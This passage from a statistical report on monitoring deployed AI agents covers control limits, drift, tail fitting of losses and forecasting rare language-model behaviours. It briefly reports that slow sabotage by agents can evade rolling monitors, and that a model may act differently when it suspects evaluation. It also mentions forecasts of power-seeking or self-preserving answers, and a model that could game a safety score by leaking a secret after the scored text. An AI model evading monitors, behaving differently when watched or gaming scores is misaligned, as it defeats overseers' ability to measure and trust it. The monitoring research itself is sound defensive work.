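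After 30 days the window contains only data from after the step, and the rolling limit can no longer detect it. Helm and colleagues prove this for any window length. If a step raises every value by the same amount, the mean and the limit also rise by that amount once the window has filled with later data. The chance of an alarm is then exactly the ordinary false-alarm rate.

A shorter window follows changes more closely but gives a noisier estimate. For a steady drift of δ failures a day, a standard deviation of σ and a window of w days, the window's mean lags by about δw/2 and has a standard error of σ/√w. The sum of their squares is smallest when

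w = (2σ²/δ²)^(1/3).

For the invented drift, this window is about 17 days. It works well for estimating today's failure rate if the operator knows roughly how fast the drift is, but a limit calculated from it would still rise as failures increase.

Helm and colleagues compared fixed and rolling limits in groups of AI agents that learned from one another. Five simulated agents exchanged answers to 50 questions, ten of which had answers that changed occasionally. Each agent started with a different part of the answers and could learn the rest only by asking. Helm and colleagues reduced each round's answers to a single number that reflected how much the group's behaviour differed from its behaviour in other rounds.

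With a fixed reference window of rounds 100 to 300, the group's ordinary learning soon pushed the number below the lower limit and set off repeated alarms. A rolling window of the latest 200 rounds kept the number mostly within its limits, but those limits also adjusted to slow sabotage, so the other agents' accuracy declined without a clear signal.

This is good evidence that the problem can occur, but it doesn't show how often it would in a real deployment. The mathematical results assume that, in normal operation, the values are independent and come from one distribution, and Helm and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails even in their own simulation. They also calculated each round's number using data from later rounds, which an operator of a live service wouldn't have.

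From these results Helm and colleagues conjecture, without a general proof, that no monitor can both ignore legitimate change and catch all harmful drift. How much this trade-off matters may depend on what the operator plots. Their number measures how much the agents' behaviour has changed, whether for better or worse, whereas a failure count should fall when the agents learn something useful. An operator can therefore keep a fixed upper limit on failures without an alarm every time the agents learn. The trade-off returns when failures rise for an acceptable reason, such as customers bringing harder jobs, and someone has to decide whether the higher level is tolerable.

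It seems sensible to run both kinds of limit. The rolling one can catch a sudden jump even after the service has drifted, and the fixed one stops a slow decline from becoming normal. The operator should move the fixed limit only after a person has found the reason for the new level and accepted it. (Change detection, which adds up small deviations, and adaptive conformal limits, which respond to recent misses, are the usual tools for continuous monitoring.)

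For planned updates, the operator can also run the old and new versions side by side, sending a random share of tasks to the new one. Both versions then face the same customers, attackers and graders, so a difference between them is evidence that the update caused it. If 10% of the invented service's tasks go to the new version for a week, an unchanged failure rate would produce about 14 failures. If the operator halts the update at 21 or more failures, and failures are independent, the chance of halting a harmless update is about 5%, and the chance of halting one that doubles the failure rate is about 93%. The operator would miss an update that raises the rate by 10% about 90% of the time. A side-by-side test also compares only what its graders measure, as OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic update showed.

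### What a past record cannot assure

Any guarantee about later data needs an assumption about how fast the service can change. In *MLDEMON*, Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022) study how to monitor a deployed model's accuracy when human-checked labels are expensive. They point out that if the distribution can change in any way, no labelling strategy can guarantee reasonable performance. They therefore assume that the probability of any event changes by at most a fixed amount, Δ, from one query to the next. The model's accuracy can then also change by at most Δ per query.

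The operator of the invented service could make a similar assumption, such as that the mean never rises by more than 0.1 failures a day, which is a daily increase of one in a million in the failure probability of a task. On the first day after the 60-day reference period, the average logged day is 30.5 days old, so the true mean could be about 3 failures above the logged one. A limit that allows for this is about 38. Sixty days later the limit is about 44, because the true mean could by then be about 9 above the logged one. The operator can defend these limits in a safety report if the assumption is sound. For alarms, 35 is still the better limit, because the higher limits allow for the drift that the operator wants to notice.

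The assumption can't be confirmed from the record. Setting Δ at 1 is always safe, since no probability can change by more than that, but it gives no useful bound. Any smaller value has to come from knowledge of the service, such as a rule that no update may reach more than 1% of tasks on its first day. Ginart and colleagues argue that gradual change is realistic for many systems, because they may answer hundreds or thousands of queries an hour while drift takes days or weeks. But in one of their own examples, a face-recognition system has to handle masks after a pandemic suddenly makes people wear them, and the routing error at Anthropic also grew abruptly.

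Watching the inputs more closely doesn't solve this. Suppose an airline changes its refund rules. The invented service receives the same requests and gives the same replies as before, but some of those replies are now wrong. Ginart and colleagues note that when only the relation between a request and its correct answer changes, no detector can find the change from the requests alone. They also prove that asking for labels only when the inputs look unusual has no useful worst-case guarantee, whichever detector is used. The operator needs people to check some tasks on a regular schedule, even when nothing looks wrong.

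Even perfect labels describe only conditions that have already occurred. Suppose two services have behaved identically until tonight, but tomorrow only one will receive an update that makes a tenth of its tasks fail. Their logs have the same distribution, so any formula applied to those logs gives both services the same limit with the same stated confidence. More data from before the update would make the limit more precise but couldn't distinguish the two services. Records made during an assessment also can't establish how often a system fails in ordinary use if it behaves differently when nobody is assessing it. Anthropic has acknowledged, Exame reports, that Opus 5.5 often seems to suspect it is being evaluated.

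An operator can still learn something about new conditions from how often past changes caused trouble. The sample size is then the number of changes, not the number of tasks the service handled. Suppose the invented service has been through 20 updates without a serious fault. If each update independently had a 14% chance of causing one, all 20 would avoid it about 5% of the time, because 0.86 to the power 20 is about 0.05. The 95% upper bound on the chance that the next update causes a serious fault is therefore about 14%, assuming the next update resembles the previous 20.

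## Estimating severe failures from the largest observations

The worst failure of the coming year will probably cause a larger loss than any on record, so an operator who wants to bound it has to extrapolate from past losses. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and tails, does this by fitting a curve to the largest recorded losses and extending it beyond them. It leaves out the small losses because the middle of a distribution is a poor guide to its tail.

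The invented log can't support such a fit because 1,199 of its losses are $10 and the other is $1 million. Suppose instead that its 1,200 failures in 60 days varied widely in cost, and that 100 of them cost more than $1,000.

### Losses above a threshold

The operator first picks a high threshold, u, and keeps only the losses above it. Here u is $1,000. Averages of many independent observations tend towards a bell curve under broad conditions, and a similar theorem covers exceedances. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a threshold tend towards a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. *A sub-asymptotic model for bivariate threshold exceedances* (2026) traces this result to Balkema and de Haan in 1974 and Pickands in 1975. Under this distribution, a loss above u also exceeds some larger amount x with probability

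(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale, σ, sets the size of a typical excess over the threshold, and ξ is the tail index. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ), an exponential tail. When ξ is negative, losses cannot exceed u − σ/ξ.

The operator chooses the σ and ξ that make the 100 logged losses most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Suppose this gives a σ of $500 and a ξ of 0.5. A loss above $1,000 then has a one in four chance of exceeding $2,000 and a one in 100 chance of exceeding $10,000, so the log should contain about one loss above $10,000. With the same σ and a ξ of zero, the chance of exceeding $10,000 would be about one in 66 million.

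The theorem holds exactly only in the limit, so any real threshold is a compromise. A high threshold leaves too few losses to fit, while a low one leaves more but, as *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) points out, the formula may not describe them accurately. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) puts its threshold at the 90th percentile of the data. The invented threshold is slightly higher, keeping only the top 8% of losses.

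If the formula is right above $1,000, it is also right above every higher threshold. Raising the threshold by v leaves ξ unchanged and increases the scale to σ + ξv. At a threshold of $2,000, the invented fit should therefore give a ξ of 0.5 again and a scale of $1,000. As well as checking the mean-excess plot, the operator can refit at several thresholds and look for a range over which ξ stays roughly constant. *Distributional Fitting and Tail Analysis of Lead-Time Compositions* (2026), a study of Airbnb bookings, treats erratic estimates at high thresholds as a reason to rely on lower ones. With the invented losses, chance would explain some of the erratic estimates at high thresholds, because only about 25 losses exceed $2,000.

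The fit also assumes that the losses are independent and come from one distribution. If a single faulty tool caused 40 of the 100 large losses, the operator should add those 40 together and fit the distribution to the total loss from each incident instead of the loss from each failure.

### The loss exceeded about once a year

A return level is the loss that the service exceeds, on average, once in a chosen period. The invented service has 100 losses above $1,000 in 60 days, or about 608 a year. For the yearly return level, the expected number of losses above x must be 1:

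608 × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ) = 1.

Solving for x gives

x = u + (σ/ξ)(608^ξ − 1).

With a σ of $500 and a ξ of 0.5, this is 1,000 + 1,000 × (24.7 − 1), or about $24,700. The same calculation for 60 days gives $10,000, so the operator should expect the largest loss in the coming year to be about two and a half times the largest in a typical 60-day log.

If large losses arrive independently, the service has a 63% chance of exceeding the yearly return level at least once in any given year, so the return level is not a safe upper limit. An operator who wants 95% confidence that no loss in the year will exceed the limit needs one that is exceeded only 0.051 times a year on average, which is about $109,000. If the fit were exactly right, the probability of at least one failure costing more than $1 million in the coming year would be only 0.06%.

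The return level also leaves open how large a loss will be once it exceeds that level. For this, the operator can calculate the average loss beyond a quantile, which people in finance call expected shortfall or conditional value at risk. Under the fitted distribution, losses above the threshold exceed it by σ/(1 − ξ) on average. Applying the rule for raising a threshold, the average loss among those above a higher level q is

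q + (σ + ξ(q − u))/(1 − ξ).

Losses above $24,700 therefore average about $49,300. An operator whose reserve equals the return level could cover only about half of the average loss above it.

As ξ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero, and when ξ is 1 or more the average is infinite. The return level is still finite. With the same scale and a ξ of 1.2, which is at the low end of the estimates for cyber losses, the once-a-year loss would be about $914,000. A safety report could state that figure, but not a finite average for losses beyond it.

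### How uncertain the estimate is

With n independent exceedances, the standard error of the estimated ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) takes this formula from the statistician Richard Smith. For the invented log, the standard error is 1.5/10, or 0.15, so the 95% interval is 0.5 ± 0.29, or roughly 0.2 to 0.8. The table shows how the results vary over this range if the scale stays at $500.

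| Tail index ξ | Loss exceeded about once a year | Average loss beyond that level | Chance of a loss above $1 million within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $7,500 | $9,800 | almost zero |
| 0.5 | $24,700 | $49,300 | 0.06% |
| 0.8 | $106,000 | $528,000 | 6% |

Across the three rows, the return level varies by a factor of 14 and the average loss beyond it by a factor of 54, even though all three rows are at least roughly compatible with the same 100 losses.

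Holding the scale fixed is a simplification, because a fit with a smaller ξ needs a larger scale to match the same losses. The usual textbook interval lets both vary and extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimated return level. The standard error here is about $14,600, so the interval runs from −$4,000 to $53,000. A negative return level is impossible, and the upper end is much too low. The interval is symmetric, but the return level rises far more when ξ increases than it falls when ξ decreases by the same amount.

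A profile-likelihood interval can extend further above the estimate than below it. For each candidate return level, the operator takes all the pairs of ξ and σ that would produce it and finds the one that makes the logged losses most probable. The interval keeps the candidates for which the logarithm of that probability is within 1.92 of its value for the best fit overall. The 1.92 comes from a chi-squared distribution and gives about 95% confidence in large samples. If the 100 losses were spread just as the fitted distribution predicts, the interval would run from about $10,500, a little under half the estimate, to about $118,000, almost five times the estimate.

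Even this interval covers only sampling error. In *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026) consider using the same distribution to set alarm thresholds for machines such as vehicles. They call the result "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee". They say validation must also account for how the operator chose the threshold, dependence, how well the distribution fits, and change between calibration and deployment. If dependence meant that the 100 exceedances in the invented example carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, the standard error of ξ would be about 0.34 and its interval would extend from below zero to above 1. The log would then be compatible with both a thin tail and an infinite average loss.

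### Forecasting rare behaviour before deployment

A developer testing a new model has no log of large losses and may see no failures in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, proposes a way to apply extreme value theory in this situation. The method measures how close the model comes to failing on each test query, using the elicitation probability, p, which is the probability that one randomly sampled answer to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model answers safely 9,999 times in 10,000 has a p of 0.0001. It would almost always look safe in a test that samples one answer, but its p still provides information about the tail.

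They convert each p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p and has no upper or lower end. They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score increases. A straight line here means an exponential tail, so the method sets ξ to zero on this scale instead of estimating it. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the much smaller shares that matter in deployment.

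Suppose, for example, that the line puts the worst query among 100 at a p of 10⁻⁶ and the worst among 1,000 at 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have an exponent of 2.67, or a p of about 0.002, and the worst of 100,000 an exponent of 1.78, or a p of about 0.017. A developer who had never seen the behaviour in testing could forecast that some query in deployment would produce it about once in 60 attempts.

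Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They compared the line with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores using their mean and standard deviation. This method is similar to setting a limit at the mean plus k standard deviations, because both infer the tail from the bulk of the data.

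The simpler method underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail fit. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250, while the tail fit's was 1.7, or a factor of about 50. Increasing the test set from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the tail fit's error by 0.68 orders of magnitude but the simpler method's by only 0.08. In forecasts of the share of queries that would exceed a given p, more data increased the simpler method's error from 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude, while the tail fit's fell from 0.84 to 0.76. More data gave a more precise estimate of the middle of the distribution, but the bell curve still had the wrong tail.

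An average error of a factor of 50 is still large. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the tail fit's forecasts for the worst query were within one order of magnitude of the actual value. If that figure and the average describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. A developer should therefore treat a single forecast as a warning about when failures might appear, not as a bound with a known confidence.

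Most of these tests also used an easily calculated stand-in for the behaviour, the probability of one particular sentence. In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of the time the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query's p would exceed one half. They also forecast how often system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) would lead the model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers. Those forecasts were accurate too, but the questions were multiple-choice, and Jones and colleagues caution that the model may behave differently on open-ended tasks.

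Their main caveat is distribution shift. The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but attackers adapt and users find new applications. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so it depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test, and the test may be too small to reach the true tail. They checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas a test of 1,000 queries before a deployment of a billion would require forecasting over six.

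### Why the forecasts can be too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) breaks the forecast error into parts. One is noise, which on average makes forecasts from a line through ten points too high. This may be why Jones and colleagues found fewer underestimates than overestimates. Another is curvature, which makes the forecast too low when the scores have a fatter tail than an exponential, because the true curve then bends away from the line.

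The most worrying problem is that rare kinds of task may be missing from the test. A kind that makes up one in 10,000 requests has a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000, yet the hypothetical service would receive about ten of them a day. If the model handles that missing kind badly, extending the line more carefully won't reveal this, because the highest scores in the test come only from other kinds of task.

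Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts on real prompts were also too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots, and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. In one case, chosen to show a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about one-sixtieth of the highest probability among 2,050 other prompts. Anthropic's results may differ because Jones and colleagues generated all the queries for a substance from a single template, which made their test sets unlikely to lack a whole kind of query.

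Forecasts become less accurate when queries shift between test and deployment. In another experiment, a model had to keep a password secret from users who tried various tricks. When testing included only the mildest tricks and deployment included the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions can be very similar by standard measures and still differ by any amount in the far tail. An operator therefore can't justify a forecast by showing that test queries and real ones are similar on average.

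They propose fine-tuning the model so that its highest scores lie closer to the line, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. However, a model could lower its scores without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password after the part of its reply that the score measures. Schwarzer and Niekum looked for this in 4-billion-parameter models and found no leaks in thousands of longer replies. They recommend checking for this with measurements that were not used in training.

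The forecasts also need accurate values of p, which take many samples to estimate when p is small. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then reweight them by how likely the original model was to give each answer. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, although the method requires access to the model's weights. They also found that harmless-looking wording changes could shift p by several orders of magnitude, so a test with one wording per request can miss much of the risk.

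Angell and colleagues used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and report that the predictions were reliable. This test is easier than predicting failures in deployment. The dataset contained 25 rewordings of each of only 309 requests, so a random split would put versions of nearly every request in both parts. The predictions also covered little more than twice as many rewordings as they were based on.

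Developers can avoid extrapolation by measuring failures on realistic traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take conversations from an earlier deployment, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next response. This directly estimates how often unwanted behaviour will occur, but Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) that the estimates become imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough.

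Eshra and colleagues instead estimate the probability of rare behaviour in stages. They run random prompts, keep those with the most extreme responses, generate variations whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeat. If each stage keeps the top tenth, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models produce extremely long answers. But the probability depends on the prompt distribution, and their prompts were artificial strings of words. They describe the results as reference measures for comparing models and warn against reading them as deployment rates. Estimating those rates still requires prompts that resemble what users will send.

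### How many exceedances a tail index needs

Zhou tested whether ξ can distinguish language models that look equally toxic by other measures. Four open-weight models each completed 30,000 prompts, and a classifier called Detoxify gave every completion a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Before these runs, Zhou set the conditions for comparing two models. Their average scores must match, and so must their averages over the worst tenth of completions. Each model must also have at least 500 exceedances, a generalized Pareto distribution must fit both, and ξ must stay stable at neighbouring thresholds. A difference in ξ then counts only if it is larger than 0.1 and the two confidence intervals don't overlap.

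A pilot run shows why the number of exceedances matters. When Zhou added random noise to one model's inputs, using 2,000 prompts, the estimate of ξ rose from 0.69 to 0.97. The data passed a standard test of fit, but each estimate used only 100 exceedances, so the difference of 0.28 had a standard error of about 0.26. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ between two tail indices near ξ, at the usual 5% significance level, each needs about

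15.7 × (1 + ξ)²/Δ²

exceedances. When ξ is near zero, detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570 exceedances, or 31,400 prompts if the threshold is the 95th percentile. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes four times as many. Zhou's own criteria are stricter than this test and reach an 80% chance only for differences about one and a half times as large.

The invented service has a ξ of 0.5. To detect whether an update changed ξ by 0.1, an operator needs about 3,530 large losses from each version, which would take almost six years per version at 100 large losses every 60 days. Even estimating ξ for a single version with an interval of 0.4 to 0.6 takes about 860 large losses, or 17 months. An operator who changes the model every two months will therefore never have a precise estimate of the tail index for the model in use. They can pool data across versions if they assume that updates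 don't change the tail, but they can't check that assumption with the same data.

A researcher who tries only one threshold can also report a false finding in good faith. Zhou compared every pair of models at five thresholds. At the 97th percentile, a pair with a difference of 0.139 met every requirement except stability, but no pair did so at the other four thresholds. The protocol rejected the result because one model's ξ changed too much at neighbouring thresholds.

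The protocol found no difference in tail shape between any of the models, but this is weak evidence that their tails are alike. Only one pair had averages close enough to qualify. Its estimated difference in tail shape was 0.095, and the criteria would detect a true difference of 0.1 less than half the time. Zhou acknowledges that the protocol has yet to accept a difference on real data, so its ability to detect one there is untested.

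### Tail shape and the scale of measurement

On Detoxify's own scale, the four models had a ξ of 0.9 to 1.2 at the 95th percentile, which would make toxicity almost as fat-tailed as cyber losses, but the generalized Pareto distribution fitted only one of them. Zhou then converted each score s to its logit, log(s/(1 − s)), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. At the 99th percentile of the logits for the same completions, the distribution fitted all four models and ξ was between −0.18 and zero, which means the tails were no longer fat.

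Those fat tails couldn't have continued indefinitely on the original scale, because scores can't exceed 1 and any distribution with a positive ξ gives some probability to scores above 1. The relationship between scores and logits helps explain why the fat tails appeared. Most of the toxicity scores were far below 1, and a score that small is almost equal to e^logit. If logits have an exponential tail with mean excess β, so that the chance of exceeding y falls as e^(−y/β), then the chance that e^logit exceeds x falls as x^(−1/β). This is a power law with a tail index of β, and it holds until the scores approach 1.

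The ξ of monetary losses also depends on the unit of measurement. The invented losses above $1,000 follow a power law with a ξ of 0.5, but their logarithms have an exponential tail with a ξ of zero, and their squares have a ξ of 1. Calling failures fat-tailed therefore means little without stating the unit.

Quantiles can be converted directly from one scale to another. For example, the logarithm of the yearly return level is the yearly return level of the logarithms, so Jones and colleagues can extend a line on the scale of ψ and convert the result back to a probability. Averages can't be converted this way, so an operator who wants the average loss beyond a quantile should work on a scale on which harm adds up, such as dollars or hours lost. Toxicity scores are unsuitable because two completions with a score of 0.5 don't do the same harm as one with a score of 1.

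Converting a toxicity score to a logit can't add information about how much harm a text would do, because the classifier estimates only how likely the text is to be toxic. Zhou gives three completions that Detoxify scored between 0.995 and 0.998: a violent threat in a story, a sports fan's rant and a quarrel between passengers and a driver. Their logits are about 5.4, 5.3 and 6.1, so the quarrel ranks as the most extreme.

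Zhou shows that when many scores lie close to the maximum, the estimate of ξ approaches −1 as the threshold approaches that maximum. A ξ of −1 describes values spread evenly up to a fixed maximum. An auditor might mistake this limit on the score for a limit on the harm. Elicitation probabilities also have a maximum, which is 1. A developer can forecast that some query will almost always produce dangerous instructions, but can't use that forecast to estimate how much damage someone could do with them.

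## Bounding the failure rate and the average harm

An operator can bound the rate of a failure that has never happened without knowing how much harm it would cause, but can bound the average harm only if something limits the tail of the harm distribution.

### No severe failures in 6 million tasks

Suppose the invented service counts it as a severe failure when an agent sends one customer's file to another, and the 60-day log contains no such failure. If each task independently has probability p of a severe failure, the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)^n. The Clopper–Pearson bound for zero failures is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

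(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true failure rate is above the bound, the chance of a log with no failures is less than 5%, so the operator can state it with 95% confidence.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. It agrees with the exact figures in *R-BED* (2026), where 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials bound the failure rate below 10%, 1% and 0.1%. The 3 is for 95% confidence and falls to 2.3 at 90%, so *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control policies learned by trial and error, needs about 45 clean episodes instead of 59 to bound the failure rate below 5%.

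For 6 million clean tasks the bound is 5 in 10 million. The service handles 36.5 million tasks a year, so the log is compatible with about 18 severe failures a year. Ten times the traffic would make the bound per task ten times lower but leave the yearly bound unchanged, because there would be ten times as many tasks. Whatever the volume, after 60 clean days the operator can rule out only rates above 3 per 60 days. To claim at most one severe failure a year, the operator needs three clean years.

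If the log contains failures, the Clopper–Pearson method finds the failure probability p at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. With one severe failure, 4.74 replaces the 3 and the bound rises to 29 a year. For all 1,200 recorded failures, the method gives a bound of 21.0 per 100,000 tasks, close to the 21.1 calculated earlier from the daily counts.

A failure rate of five in 10 million is less strict than it sounds. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025), a forum post, collects tolerable failure rates from engineering standards, including IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. For systems in continuous use, the least demanding level of IEC 61508 allows one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Eighteen failures a year is one per 480 hours, about 200 times that rate.

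### Clusters, updates and missed failures

The bound assumes that tasks fail independently. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with one extra number, λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. When failures are rare, the upper bound becomes about

3/(n(1 − λ)).

If λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average. The upper bound from the clean log is still 18 runs a year, but 18 runs would now contain about 180 failures. If λ is 1, every task has the same outcome as the first, so 6 million clean tasks provide no more evidence than one. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make a reliability assessment extremely optimistic.

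If a severe fault would break every task on a given day, the operator can also count days instead of tasks. The log then contains 60 observations instead of 6 million, and the operator can conclude only that fewer than about one day in 20 is bad. Clustering is milder in the earlier example of batches of 50, where dividing the number of tasks by the design effect of 5.9 gives a bound of about 108 severe failures a year.

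If the operator changes the prompt every two weeks and counts only tasks run on the current version, the log shrinks to 1.4 million tasks without a failure and the bound rises to 78 failures a year. Tasks from earlier versions may still be useful evidence. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, develop a cautious Bayesian method for using an old system's failure history to assess its replacement. Adding the old tasks to the new ones would assume that the update did not make the system less reliable.

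Missed severe failures also weaken the bound. If the detector catches only a share s of severe failures, the chance of a clean log depends on s × p instead of p, so the bound on p must be divided by s. If it catches one in five, a clean 60-day log is consistent with up to about 91 severe failures a year.

### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers had this argument about aircraft software long before AI agents. A common requirement for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what testing could contribute to such a claim. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and has watched a system run for t₀ hours without failure, they calculate the chance of a further t hours without failure as

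t₀/(t₀ + t).

After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t₀ failure-free hours is always one half. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. At the invented service, 60 days without a severe failure give only a 14% chance of a year without one.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. They found that 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years, on average, to produce one failure.

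Repairing faults as they appear doesn't remove the problem. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the system less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the mean time to failure rose by a factor of 3.7 while total testing time rose by a factor of 11.7. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they point out that there is no limit to how much worse this can make the system.

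Both papers reach their numbers by treating software as a black box with a constant failure rate. Butler and Finelli add that a changing rate would require even more testing. Their calculations allow much shorter testing for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. A system that gets one input a day but can process a test input in a tenth of a second would need 1.3 years of testing instead of more than a million. AI agents partly fit this description, since a developer can run many test tasks in parallel. At an assumed 10 cents per task, the 110 million clean tasks needed to support a claim of one severe failure a year would cost $11 million.

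This makes it practical to test more claims. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing allows far larger simulated tests, but argue that confidence is then limited by how far the test environment and the program that judges each result can be trusted. They also say that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget, and is not a fixed number such as one failure in 10,000 uses, which is how their earlier paper is commonly read.

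The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. A fleet must drive 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars cause less than one death per 100 million miles. *CUBICS* (2026) calls such demonstrations impractical for rare catastrophic events and gives this as a reason to use Bayesian methods. These methods update an initial belief as evidence arrives and can let the failure rate vary with driving conditions. They help if good evidence supports the initial belief. Otherwise, Littlewood and Strigini's objection applies. In their example, an assessor who wants to claim an even chance of a million failure-free hours after only 1,000 hours of testing must essentially have believed the claim before the test began.

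Kaur calculates how far a clean test of an AI model, meaning one that finds no harm, should shift an auditor's belief about the model's harm rate. A clean result on 520 prompts is 77% as likely if the rate is 1 in 1,000 as if it is half that, so it is only weak evidence for the lower rate. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same result is about 14 times less likely under the higher rate, which is strong evidence for the lower one. With at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot shift the odds between a rate and half that rate by even a factor of two when the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

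Kaur concludes that below such a rate, testers should look for more revealing tests instead of larger ones. If an attack would succeed 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one, a single failed attempt gives as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The arithmetic is right, but the 90% and 10% are illustrative. A tester who has never seen the severe failure has no unsafe model on which to measure the 90% figure.

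*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds a different quantity, the probability that the next task fails in a way nobody has yet seen. Developers can often fix known failures or plan for them, so the unseen kinds matter most when they decide whether to stop testing. The classic Good-Turing estimate of this probability is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of tasks. If 12 kinds appear once each in the invented log, the estimate is 2 in a million, or one new kind about every five days.

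Li and colleagues replace this estimate with an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it. On real records of coding agents, their bound was tighter than a standard Good–Turing bound designed for only one check. Their bound requires independent tasks, drawn either from the distribution the system will face in deployment or from one that differs from it in a known way. It also counts a new kind of failure the same whether it costs $10 or $100 million, so it doesn't limit the average harm.

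### Why average harm has no automatic upper bound

Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved in 1956 that no useful upper confidence bound on a mean exists without some restriction on the tail of the distribution. Any formula that always gives a finite bound will fall short of its stated confidence for some distributions.

To see why, suppose each task at the invented service also has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a $100 million loss. This would add $10 to the average harm per task, about 60 times the 17 cents in the log. At the service's volume, such a loss would happen three or four times a year. Yet the chance that 6 million tasks include no such loss is (1 − 0.0000001)^6,000,000, or 55%.

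A log without the event looks the same as the log of a service without this risk. If a formula gives a bound below $10 for such logs, it is wrong at least 55% of the time for the service that has the risk, although its stated error rate is 5%. A valid 95% bound could fall below $10 for at most about 9% of these logs, because 9% of 55% is about 5%.

If the event is rarer and costlier, such as a $1 trillion loss with a probability of 1 in a billion, it adds $1,000 to the average and is missing from the log 99.4% of the time. For any finite bound that a formula gives on ordinary-looking logs, some rarer and larger loss would push the true mean above it. Any upper bound that is valid for every distribution must therefore be infinite at least 95% of the time. *A New Approach to Tests and Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (2014) applies the same reasoning to bounds on a whole distribution.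 The limit on what a valid method can do again depends on (1 − ε)^n, the chance that an event of probability ε does not occur in n observations.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the theorem for quantities with no limit in either direction, but losses can't fall below zero, so a lower bound on their mean is possible. By Markov's inequality, there is at most a 5% chance that a log's average is 20 or more times the true mean. The invented log averages 17 cents, so the true mean is, with 95% confidence, at least 0.84 cents. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) develops tests for such data that allow infinite variance. The log alone can therefore be enough for an auditor to show that a service does more harm on average than its operator claims, but not for the operator to show that the harm is below a given level.

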